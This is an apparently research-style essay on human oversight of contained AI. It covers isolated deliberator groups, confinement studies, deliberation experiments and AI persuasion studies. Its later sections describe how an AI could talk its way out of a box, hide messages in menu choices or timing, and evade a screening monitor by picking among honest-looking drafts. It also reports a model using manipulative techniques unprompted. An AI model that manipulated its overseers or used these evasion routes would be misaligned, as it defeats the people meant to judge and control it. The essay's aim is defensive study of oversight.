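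A lottery seems best suited to choosing people who decide what risks are acceptable, because expertise doesn't settle that question. They could hear from experts, as citizens' assemblies do, and officials could set the rules publicly before anyone knew who the members were. But whoever chose the experts could steer the group without choosing any of its members. One remedy would be to let opposing sides each choose some of the experts.

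An institute could also choose the unexposed reserve at random, rather than let its members select themselves. It could ask for researchers willing either to work with the models or to stay away from them, then toss a coin to assign each one. Later differences between the groups would then be better evidence of the models' effects. The researchers who stayed away would be unable to do much of today's AI safety work, which consists of studying those models.

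### When the group has the power

Isolated people might abuse their position, or somebody else might use them. The danger is greatest with Harms's principals. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses four things that have made institutions unstable in the past: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social changes that favour new values, and rebellion from within. Five people with a very capable and obedient AI could probably resist invasion and rebellion. They would still grow old, but they could choose successors who agreed with them.

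If three of the five members can command the AI, an attacker needs to win over only three people. If every order needs all five, one stubborn or corrupted member can prevent the others from correcting a dangerous system. It seems better to require unanimity for irreversible actions but let any one member stop the AI. Stopping it can do harm, since rivals may gain while it is idle, but people can usually restart it.

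Secrecy removes an outside check, because people can't protect their interests against a group they have never heard of. The note *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power* argues that control of information has played a significant role in coups and in democratic backsliding. If everyone correctly understood their own interests, would-be autocrats would struggle to win a popular majority, though an executive with enough power could act without one. A character in the dath ilan stories admits that corrupted Keepers could be steering civilisation through what they oppose, since what the Keepers oppose mostly doesn't happen.

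Whoever controls the information coming in also has power. Deliberators who learn about the world from only one official may decide as that official would have, while sincerely believing they decided independently. Several people with different interests could prepare the news together, but each would be another possible channel for manipulation.

The public could know the group's powers, its voting rule and the date when its authority ends, even if its discussions are private. Publishing the members' names would let journalists look for conflicts of interest, but it would also tell attackers whose families to threaten. Keeping the names secret until the members are in isolation would help prevent bribery but would do little to protect their relatives.

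### Consent and leaving

People can agree to a year in a closed facility, but they can't know how they will feel in the ninth month, so their consent has to include a way to leave. In the sealed room, the operator can leave by pressing a button, and only the rest of the episode is lost.

Everyone on the island knows all of its secrets, so anyone who leaves takes them along. The author acknowledges that the islanders would therefore have to imprison people who wanted to go, possibly for life. Someone might become religious and decide that the project is against God's will, or learn that their parents are ill and want to see them. Children born on the island, who never agreed to anything, might want to explore the world. The author expects outsiders to consider such imprisonment evil.

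The suggested compromise lets people stop working and keep the same standard of living, with psychologists available on the island. Disruptive members could go to a comfortable prison that limits whom they may meet, and everyone would know how they were being treated. This is kinder than an ordinary prison, but members still couldn't go home, even to see a dying parent. If 2 per cent of the members who had been willing to stay changed their minds each year, about 100 of an original 300 would have wanted to leave within twenty years. A group held against its will is also a poor trusted resource, because its members may vote for whatever gets them out soonest.

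Limiting what each person knows and setting a fixed term would make it easier to let people leave. Under the island proposal, however, leaders may not keep secrets from the other members, which is a sensible rule because members could otherwise not tell what they were helping with. It may be safer to give deliberators questions whose answers will eventually be public. Someone who left early might then embarrass the project or reveal which way the group was leaning, but would have no lasting secret to sell.

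The committee in *The AI Box Box* raises a different problem of consent, because members who agree to the drug beforehand may not remember afterwards whether they asked to stop or were mistreated. They would need an independent observer whose memory was intact, but that observer would then know what the members were supposed to forget.

Members of the unexposed reserve can leave at any time by using a chatbot. This does them no obvious harm, but if they don't tell the organisers, their departure may go unnoticed and could spoil the comparison for years.

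## Do people stay reliable and judge well when shut away for a long time?

People who agree to spend a year in a closed facility may keep their promise and still sleep badly, quarrel, or talk one another into foolish decisions. Two kinds of research address this, with little overlap. Space agencies and polar programmes have followed small crews through months of confinement, but have mostly measured sleep, mood and alertness. Other researchers have tested how groups form judgements, but only over a few minutes or days.

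The confinement studies matter mainly for deliberators, because members of the unexposed reserve would live at home and the operator in the sealed room can leave after each episode.

### Six men in a mock spacecraft

Mars-500 was a simulated flight to Mars that ran in Moscow from June 2010 to November 2011. Six men spent 520 days in linked modules totalling 550 cubic metres, about the volume of a large house. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, gave them weekly questionnaires on mood, depression and conflict. The men also took a three-minute alertness test, pressing a button whenever a counter appeared on a screen, and wore wristbands that recorded their sleep.

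The crew's average scores are reassuring, but the men differed widely. On a scale from 0 to 100, the mean depression score was about 1.5 in the first half of the mission and about 3 in the second. Confusion ratings rose from 4.6 in the first quarter to 7.7 in the last. Nobody left early. The scores below are each man's means for the whole mission, again out of 100. Basner and colleagues identify the men only by letter.

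| Crew member | Depression | Stress | Tiredness | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 10.1 | Split his sleep between night and day |
| b | 0 | 0.3 | 12.2 | Drifted onto a 25-hour day |
| c | 0 | 21.5 | 41.8 | None |
| d | 0.4 | 1.1 | 8.7 | None |
| e | 12.1 | 31.1 | 37.2 | Some symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks |
| f | 0.5 | 31.5 | 42.3 | Worsening insomnia |

Basner and colleagues conclude that only crew members c and d showed neither disturbed behaviour nor distress, though c rated himself about as tired as f, who had insomnia. Crew member f slept six and a half hours a night on average and accounted for 64 per cent of the crew's lapses on the alertness test. For a fifth of the mission, a and b were asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others were asleep. A deliberating group with two such members would often have to meet without them.

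More than half the variation in the men's self-reports came from stable differences between them, and these mostly appeared early. Basner and colleagues therefore think a much shorter stay might reveal who will struggle. But it couldn't be too short, because reported stress and sleep patterns didn't change during a 105-day pilot for Mars-500, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*.

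People's own accounts of how they are coping may be unreliable. Before the mission, the men took a test that measures how much people adjust their answers to make a good impression. Crew member e scored 25 out of 100, while the others scored between 56 and 81. He may have been the only one with symptoms of depression, or the only one who would admit to them. Deliberators would have a stronger reason to hide their troubles if they could lose their place by admitting them. Wristband data and alertness tests are harder to fake, but pressing a button quickly is a different skill from weighing an argument, and none of these measures shows whether the men's judgement got worse.

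The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only 8 with one another, and crew members e and f reported 85 per cent of the total. The gap may be exaggerated, because it's probably easier to admit to a quarrel with a distant controller than with a crewmate. Still, any group that depends on outsiders for food, news and instructions could come to resent them, and resentful deliberators might dismiss accurate information from those outsiders. Basner and colleagues suggest training controllers and crew together beforehand and giving the crew more autonomy.

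### A winter at Concordia

Real isolation seems to be harder on a group. *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (Cantisani, Schmutz and colleagues, 2026) describes a crew of twelve who spent ten months at Concordia, an Antarctic station so remote that rescue in winter is barely possible. The crew filled in questionnaires in months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and wore sensors that recorded who spent time near whom.

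Loneliness and conflict rose, while cohesion and the members' ratings of their own performance fell. Cohesion changed the most on the five-point scales, dropping by roughly 0.4 points from one questionnaire to the next and by more than a point in all. Members also became more likely to suspect that other people's remarks and glances were about them. Their average score for this suspicion rose from 18.5 to 22.4 between months 3 and 6, on a scale from 16 to 80. That is still near the bottom of the scale, but one person's scores reached a level that counts as severe. The average still rose when the researchers excluded that person.

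Members reported more suspicion and conflict when they spent more time close to others. It isn't clear from the study which caused which, but it gives no reason to think that more meetings alone would help a strained group. The French and Italian members also kept increasingly to their compatriots, most of all in month 9. Language may explain much of this, but organisers who pick a group for its variety can't assume that its members will keep mixing.

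Two of the original members left for medical reasons after the first round of measurements, and others replaced them. A group of twelve deliberators could also lose two members that early.

### How far these crews resemble deliberators

*Long-term spaceflight composite stress induces depression and cognitive impairment in astronauts*, a review, lists loneliness, anxiety, paranoia and depression among the effects of isolation. It adds that data from the space station are far too scarce, so researchers rely on submarines, polar stations and mock spacecraft. Some effects may outlast the isolation. *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)*, a review of sleep research, reports that the Mars-500 crew still took longer than before to fall asleep after they came out.

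The small numbers make any estimate of risk very rough. If the two men with depressive symptoms and insomnia count as serious cases, the rate in Mars-500 was one in three. With only six people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4 to 78 per cent. Even at 4 per cent, a group of twelve would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one serious case. At one in three, it would almost certainly have at least one, and the average would be four.

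The effects of isolation are also hard to separate from the effects of the conditions that came with it. *Living on the edge*, which draws on 24 interviews with people who had lived in polar stations or Mars simulations, found that complaints about sleep were worst at Concordia, where the thin air leaves people short of oxygen. A facility at sea level would not have that problem. Repeated testing can distort the results too. In *Short-term isolation effects on the brain, cognitive performance, and sleep*, positive mood fell in every group, including people who had not been isolated, perhaps because they were tired of the questionnaires. Without a similar comparison group, repeated testing can't be ruled out as a cause of some of the decline in Mars-500 or at Concordia.

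Screening biases the results in the other direction. *During the Long Way to Mars* reports that the Mars-500 organisers chose from candidates worldwide and considered health, language and occupation. Antarctic programmes put their winter staff through rigorous physical and psychological tests, according to *It’s just that uncertainty that eats away at people*, a study of expeditioners during the COVID-19 pandemic. These crews had also chosen to go and had demanding practical work to do. Citizens drawn by lot would probably cope less well. Organisers could screen them too, but rejecting people would make the group less representative.

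Screening for a calm temperament doesn't select for good judgement. Someone who never quarrels and always sleeps well might be more likely than others to go along with a bad idea.

### Like-minded groups and mixed ones

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came from a single city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. After talking, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative.

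This doesn't prove that both cities reasoned badly, since an extreme view can be correct. But if the question has one right answer, at least one city talked itself further from it, because two groups that start on opposite sides and move further apart can't both be getting closer. The members of that group would have had no way of noticing this from inside the group.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009) thinks separation makes this worse, because a group cut off from outsiders can discredit what those outsiders know, and its members then keep drifting as they talk. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he adds that groups shift further when their members begin with extreme views or share a strong identity, as party members and lawyers do and jurors do not. Twelve strangers in a facility would start out like jurors, but after a year as the only people allowed to decide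 about a powerful AI, they would surely share an identity.

Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, are designed to prevent this. The organisers draw a random sample of the public and assign people to small groups at random. Everyone gets balanced briefing materials in advance. Participants alternate between small-group discussions, in which a moderator intervenes little, and sessions where they question experts from different sides. Nobody has to reach agreement, and the organisers discourage votes and shows of hands. Participants give their opinions in anonymous questionnaires before and after.

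Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for polarisation in 21 of these events, which involved 5,736 people in 372 groups. They put each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured polarisation as

$$P = (A_2 - A_1)\,S$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are a group's average opinion before and after the discussion. $S$ is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.6 to 0.7 has a score of 0.1, because it went towards the nearer extreme, while one that moves from 0.6 to 0.5 has a score of −0.1.

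Across 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue, the average shift was −0.022, a very slight move towards the middle. Groups polarised in 45 per cent of cases. Members of a group became only a little more alike in their views, and they did not drift towards the views of the men, the better educated or the better off. The average participant moved by about a fifth of the whole scale, so these results were not due to people refusing to change their views.

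Colorado Politics (2026) describes a Fishkin event where Republican participants' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Many of them had believed that these immigrants paid no taxes and might be a source of crime, and the discussions gave them evidence against both beliefs. This is encouraging if the briefing was accurate, but the same design could presumably also move people a long way with bad information.

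Luskin and colleagues, who include Fishkin himself, can show that the groups didn't routinely polarise, but not that their opinions improved. They define the ideal opinion as what each person would think with unlimited information and reflection, and accept that nobody can observe it. They also say there is little systematic evidence about which parts of the design are responsible for its effects. They suspect it matters a lot that participants don't have to reach a joint decision, because a group that needs one has a reason to adopt whichever view is becoming more popular. Deliberators who must tell the world whether to connect an AI to the internet do have to decide, but they could delay the decision and then vote in private.

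### Four groups of five

Other research suggests that the drift within groups can be useful if there are several groups. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions about quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, with 20 seconds for each question. Groups of five then had a minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions, after which everyone answered all eight again alone.

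The main results come from the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of only four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. On the questions people hadn't discussed, a second attempt improved the crowd's accuracy by less than 3 per cent, so the benefit came from discussion. In a smaller laboratory version, participants said they had mostly shared arguments and reasoned together, and to a lesser extent averaged their numbers or followed whoever sounded confident.

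Discussion brought the members of each group closer together but pushed the groups further apart. With a single group, this is a danger, because it may have gone a long way in the wrong direction. With several, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If a group's error consists of a bias $b$ that every group shares and a separate error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average of $m$ independent groups is

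$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Suppose $b$ is 3 and $\sigma$ is 6. One group has an expected squared error of 45, and four groups reduce it to 18. Adding more groups can't reduce it below 9, because they all share the same bias. If every group heard the same slanted expert, or had picked up the same ideas from a chatbot before going in, adding groups would make the answer look more certain without correcting that bias.

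Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, cite several later studies in which people's group answers again did better than independent ones. They also tried the method on AI models, which, unlike people, can be copied to test the effect of diversity directly. Groups of three different models gained from discussing how many disks were in a jar, or whether a scientific conference should accept a paper, but groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing. Results from small AI models may not hold for people, but this one is a mild warning about schemes like HCH, in which copies of one person consult each other.

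In the same tasks, and in forecasting football matches, one model working alone did better than the mixed groups, but which model did best depended on the task. Google's was best at disks and football, Anthropic's was best at judging papers, and nobody could have known this beforehand. That is a reasonable argument for choosing a varied group instead of looking for the one wisest person.

Discussion may not be the best way to combine human judgements. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged factual claims about science and technology after reading two AI systems argue opposite sides. Of the methods tested for combining several people's judgements, weighted voting raised accuracy the most, from 46 to 65 per cent. The judges were still wrong about a third of the time, on questions with only two possible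 answers.

### Learning from mistakes

We can learn little about feedback from these experiments, because none of them followed groups that repeatedly learned how they had done and tried again. Deliberators would get hardly any feedback, because events would settle few of their questions and they would be cut off from competition, which may discipline people's thinking.

Organisers could give the group practice questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts that can be checked within a month or old policy disputes with the names changed, and tell members their score. They could also plant errors in the briefings and count how many the members caught. A falling score would be a better warning than a mood questionnaire, but a steady score would not prove that the group still judged well on questions without answers, since people can forecast well and have terrible values.

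### What nobody has tried together

No study combined years of isolation, hard questions without known answers, and an adversary. The Mars-500 crew was isolated for long enough, but nobody asked the men to settle a moral question on behalf of the world. Participants in deliberative polls discussed difficult issues but went home within days. Navajas and colleagues asked questions with known answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and nobody was trying to mislead the participants.

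The combination could be worse than either part alone. An adversary would find it easier to divide a group after six months of growing suspicion, and a tired member may accept a flawed argument to end a meeting. The combination could also be better in some respects. Boredom was one of the problems in Mars-500, and a serious task might hold people together. No direct evidence supports either guess.

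### Size, rotation and parallel groups

One reason to prefer a fairly large group is that some members will probably struggle. If each member has a one in three chance of struggling, the rate in Mars-500, and these chances are independent, there is about a 21 per cent chance that most of a group of five will struggle, compared with about 7 per cent for a group of twelve. The independence is doubtful, since one miserable person can make the others miserable. A larger group also has more room for friendships and can lose two people without collapsing, but it can split into cliques, and each person speaks less. Groups in the deliberative polls averaged about fifteen members, but they had moderators. Isolated deliberators would need one too, and a moderator who stayed for a year would become one of the group.

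Rotation would limit how long anyone spends inside. It would also bring in people who haven't got used to the group's ideas and may be shocked by them. Newcomers will soon start to fit in, so organisers should have them write down their views before they meet anyone. There is no good evidence on planned rotation in long isolation. Concordia got two replacements early on, and cohesion still fell.

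Rotation requires many people. If a group of twelve replaces three members every three months, so that nobody stays longer than a year, it will need 69 people over five years. Organisers have to screen every one of them, and each brings in recent news, outside pressures and habits of thought picked up from AI models. Anyone who leaves can disclose what they learned inside. Newcomers must also learn what the group already understands, which is the handover problem that Ought's relay experiments explored. Rotation therefore suits a group that answers a series of separate questions better than one that spends years on a single problem.

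Parallel groups are the best-supported remedy, at least for questions that have a correct answer. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, one or two group answers were no more accurate than the average of the same people's independent answers, but three were, and four were more accurate than the average of the whole crowd. This suggests using three or four groups that have no contact with one another. The experiment also found that the same number of revised individual answers gave a better result when they came from more groups. So organisers should ask members for their private views after the discussion, as well as for the group's verdict.

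Four groups need four facilities, each with its own guards and its own channel for food and information, and an attacker who finds one weak point can corrupt a quarter of the result. If the groups share experts or briefings to save money, they will share biases too. Small groups are also the most easily wrecked by one member's severe insomnia or suspicion. If one group makes a discovery, the others can't learn of it without losing their independence, so the organisers would have to decide when sharing a discovery mattered more than keeping the groups independent.

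Someone must also combine the groups' answers. Averaging works for probability estimates but not for views about what values future AI systems should serve. If three groups recommend releasing an AI and the fourth says it has found a fatal flaw in the plan, a majority vote would discard what may be the most important finding. It would be better to have the other three groups answer the objection separately. If they couldn't, the organisers would have good reason to wait, and the fourth group would have been worth having even if its objection later proved wrong.

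## Can an AI manipulate the people who are meant to judge it?

Most of the groups in those studies had nobody working against them. An operator in the sealed room would spend whole days reading messages from a system that may gain from a wrong verdict, and isolation doesn't protect the operator from the content of those messages. Deliberators who ask an AI for help take a similar risk. The evidence on this risk comes from a series of role-played games that began in 2002 and from some large experiments published since 2025.

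### The AI-box games

People kept telling Yudkowsky that a contained AI would be safe because they would never let it out. He thought a far more intelligent mind could talk them into it, so in 2002 he played the AI against two people who doubted this, in a role-play called the AI-box experiment. He offered to pay the first gatekeeper $10 and the second $20 if they kept him contained, but both let him out.

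He then wrote down rules for later games. The players exchange text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking but may resist by any means, including stepping out of the role or refusing to be convinced by anything. The AI player may lie and may make threats within the story. The rules forbid real bribes and threats, although isolated people might face both from outsiders. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and willingly lets the AI out. Neither player may reveal anything except the result.

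In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported playing three further games for much more money. He won one, lost the next two and stopped. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage claims one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is by a player who had told a housemate that losing was impossible, then gave in after about four hours.

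Yudkowsky won three out of five games and calls the results anecdotal. The 95 per cent confidence interval for his chance of winning would run from about 15 to 95 per cent even if those games were a fair sample, which they weren't. At first he played only against people who recommended boxing an AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. The later gatekeepers struck him as merely curious, and they had more money at stake. He might have lost to them because of the stakes, the players or bad luck.

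The secrecy rule makes the games even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted it because anyone who read a transcript would say they would have resisted that particular argument. But without transcripts, nobody can rule out that a gatekeeper agreed to report a loss, perhaps to make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. A reader of the housemate story raised this possibility and suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and publicly answer a few questions. Another reader had won easily as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had also won but never bothered to report it.

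The gatekeepers also knew that no dangerous AI would escape if they gave in, so they had little to lose by giving in. On the other hand, they faced only another human, and only for an evening. The games give some reason to distrust confidence, because several people who were certain that they couldn't be persuaded say that they were persuaded. Anyone choosing operators should therefore not count such certainty in a candidate's favour.

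The rules also leave out much of the problem a real operator would face. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper deliberately releases it, so accepting a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could obviously use to escape doesn't count. But the operator of a sealed room is there to collect plans and designs, and an AI that could get people to carry out a bad plan would not have to persuade anyone to release it.

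### Fourteen minutes with a persuader

The best measurements so far come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

In the first three of the four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either an AI model or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them.

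| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the humans except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

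A fourth study measured donations. Canvassers from the same firm, which had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, competed with a single AI model to persuade people to donate to the charity from a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

This falls far short of davidad and Alfour's "superpersuasive" system, which could win over nine in ten people within minutes. Giving away part of a pound is also much easier than approving a dangerous machine. But an AI doesn't need that much power to sway a judge who is nearly undecided, and it can push hardest in those cases.

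The participants were not experts on the policies. The AI's lead over the human persuaders was somewhat smaller among those who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). That difference is real, but it gives little support to the idea that knowledge alone would protect an operator.

### What happened when the AI had to type like a person

Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back and gave each about eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They then made more factual claims, and their effect rose to 9.7 points, though this was not a significant improvement. The AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

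The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the message length and speed of the debaters in the first study, who had written 54 words after about a minute and a half. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message and answered almost at once. With them, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, instead of 37. Groups that made more claims tended to be more persuasive, whether they were humans or AI models, which suggests that the AI won mainly by supplying more material.

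A sealed room could impose the same limits with a timer and a word count. These are inexpensive and have better experimental support than most safeguards for an operator. However, the slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, about 70 per cent of its effect at full speed. It was then as persuasive as a champion debater with eight hours of special coaching, and an operator might still find such a person hard to resist.

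### Persuading people of things that are false

Policy questions have no answer key, so a participant who changed their mind may have been right to do so. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using quiz questions. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each. Some people took the quiz alone, and others took it while chatting with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. For each question, the researchers secretly told the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

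| Persuader's aim | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 89% | 85% |
| The wrong answer | 46% | 35% |

These shares include some people who would have picked the assigned answer anyway. The comparison between Claude and the human persuaders is still fair. Claude's advantage was larger when it was misleading people. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might be unhelpful.

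Claude became less persuasive over repeated interactions, whereas the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues link this to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. This is encouraging for an operator who learns whether earlier answers were right. But Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had many chances to notice. If an AI answers two hundred questions honestly and lies on the next one, its excellent record gives the operator no warning.

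The conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied also suggest that people are poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and were just as strongly associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Cohen's plan to have two AI systems debate relied on manipulation being harder to carry out than to expose. These participants had no second AI to expose manipulation, so the result doesn't refute the plan, but it suggests that a judge left alone with one AI will miss a great deal.

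Questioning the AI about its answer isn't enough either, because it gives the AI another opportunity to persuade the operator. When 72 consultants tried to check GPT-4's work by testing its facts or pushing back, the model often responded with more forceful arguments. Checking the answer against a book, or with a colleague who hasn't read the conversation, would be safer.

### When is persuasion manipulation?

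A judge who changes their mind after hearing a good argument is doing the job properly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound reasons that people can weigh for themselves, from manipulation. Manipulation deliberately bypasses people's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

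These Google DeepMind researchers gave the company's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim and had it talk to people in Britain, the United States and India. In all, 10,101 people took part. Depending on the version of the study, the model might try to turn someone against a public policy, move their imaginary savings into a riskier fund, or make them prefer one food supplement to another. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques. In another they gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read cards slanted the same way.

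The researchers looked for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. They counted them only in the policy conversations, where at least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's messages when it was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only the hidden aim. So the model sometimes used these techniques without being told to.

Using more manipulative tactics didn't reliably make the model more effective. On policy, both versions generally influenced people more than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment task, the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards, but not at reversing them. It did reverse more people's preferences about supplements. People's views changed less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other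 groups. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly.

Cohen suggested putting a second person in the room to watch for manipulation. Given this finding, an observer with a checklist of suspicious techniques would catch clumsy attempts but might see nothing wrong with a calm, polite conversation that influenced the operator more. The results also varied widely between countries and topics, so a test on British volunteers discussing investments would be a poor guide to how a mixed group would handle questions about AI.

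Ordinary conversations with AI models may even improve people's views. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models. Most discussed policy proposals, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. They compared the changes in people's views on 65 proposals with the changes in four earlier deliberative polls.

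The two sets of changes tended to go in the same direction. The control group showed no such pattern, so the discussions seem to have caused it. If a conversation with an AI moves people towards the same view as balanced evidence and careful discussion do, that is some reason to think the AI informed them rather than tricked them.

The effects of the conversations only partly matched those of the polls. The polls brought people's opinions closer together, while the conversations left them slightly further apart, though not significantly more so than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls but not after the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues also warn that an AI could move people in the same direction as a poll by very different means. About half of the proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, a subject on which the models are not neutral.

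Harmless conversations could therefore create a gap between the unexposed reserve and everyone else. A more direct test for manipulation would be whether people reject the AI's methods once they understand them. The researchers could tell participants what the AI was trying to achieve, show them which of its claims were false, and ask whether they still held their new view. If they did, that would be some evidence that the AI had persuaded them fairly. This works in an experiment because the researchers set the AI's hidden aim, but in the sealed room nobody knows whether it has one.

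### Giving the AI fewer words

As a more drastic defence than a word limit, the operators could write a fixed list of answers and only let the AI choose one.

Information theory measures a choice in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally available options. If an AI picks one of $k$ answers on each of $n$ occasions, it can send at most

$$n \log_2 k$$

bits. A choice among 16 answers therefore carries 4 bits, because 16 is 2 multiplied by itself four times. If the AI answers 250 such questions, it has sent 1,000 bits, as much as a single text of 1,000 bits. With the usual 8 bits for each character, that text would be 125 characters long, or about 20 words.

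For comparison, a typical conversation with the full-speed AI in Hackenburg's experiments contained six messages of about 294 words each, or roughly 85,000 bits counted in the same way. The slowed AI sent about 16,000 bits. With a menu of 16 answers, it would take some 4,000 questions to convey those 16,000 bits.

The slowed AI's results also show that persuasion shrinks more slowly than the channel. The AI sent about a fifth as much text but kept about 70 per cent of its effect. Cutting its claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect by about 4 points. If each further two-thirds cut in claims reduced the effect by the same amount, an AI that could make only four claims would still move people by 5 or 6 points, and one that could make a single claim would move them by 1 or 2. This rough extrapolation suggests that a channel has to be very narrow before an AI's words are harmless.

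A menu of fixed answers is probably safer than its bit count suggests, because the humans write all the sentences. An AI that can say only "option 7" can't flatter anyone or tell a moving story. It could spell out a message in code over hundreds of answers, but the operator would have to know the code to read it.

An AI that can only choose from a menu can still do harm by choosing the wrong option. One bit is enough to call an unsafe system safe. Suppose the operators have a list of about a million possible drugs and want the AI to pick one. Five answers from a menu of 16, or 20 bits, are enough to do this, since 16⁵ is 1,048,576. If one drug on the list has a terrible delayed effect, a random choice would almost certainly miss it, but an AI trying to cause harm could use those 20 bits to select it.

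A menu works best when people can list the possible answers and test the chosen one before relying on it. But operators would often want a very capable AI to supply ideas that nobody has thought to list. Similarly, deliberators could ask which of 16 objections to a plan is the strongest, but the AI's answer could not include a more important objection that was missing from the list.

The operators also have to limit everything else the AI controls. If it can choose which of 16 seconds to answer in, it can send another 4 bits with each answer, which doubles the channel's capacity. Releasing every answer on a fixed schedule would prevent this. The operators could also divide the questions among several people, or clear the AI's memory between answers so that it can't plan a long message. But if someone later read all the answers in one report, they would see all the pieces of a message together.

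### Recognising manipulation

The alternative is to let the AI write freely and have another AI screen its messages. Christiano defended this by arguing that spotting a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. Dai replied with a hard case in which the attacker imitates an ordinary conversation about ethics, and every message is something an honest person might have sent. The conversation contains a philosophical mistake that neither the reader nor the screening AI knows how to detect.

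Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest message moves the reader's view by about 1 point in either direction, and by nothing on average. The attacker drafts eight honest-looking messages each time and sends the one it expects to move the reader furthest towards its own conclusion. The best of eight moves them by about 1.4 points, which is ordinary for a single message. After 20 messages, the reader has moved about 28 points, while an honest conversation of that length would rarely move them more than 9 points either way.

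An attacker needs very little freedom in each message, since choosing one draft out of eight takes only 3 bits. This is also why Christiano was hopeful. No single message reveals the attacker, but a screening AI that can predict each message's effect will soon notice that they all push the reader in the same direction. It could then warn the reader or block the next message.

Manipulation is hard to detect because an honest conversation can also push steadily in one direction, if the evidence points that way. The defender sees only the message that arrived, not the seven drafts the attacker threw away. Christiano acknowledged this, and thought it would matter when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the reader and the screening AI don't. With a contained AI that is better than its operators at most intellectual work, this will be the case much of the time, since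 they are consulting it because it knows things they don't.

Strict screening can also limit how people's moral views develop. Dai imagined filters that model what an honest person would naturally say and treat anything else as a sign of tampering. People would then learn to avoid opinions that set off one another's filters, and their moral views could change only in ways the filters predicted. This would hinder deliberators most, since they are supposed to reach conclusions that nobody predicted.

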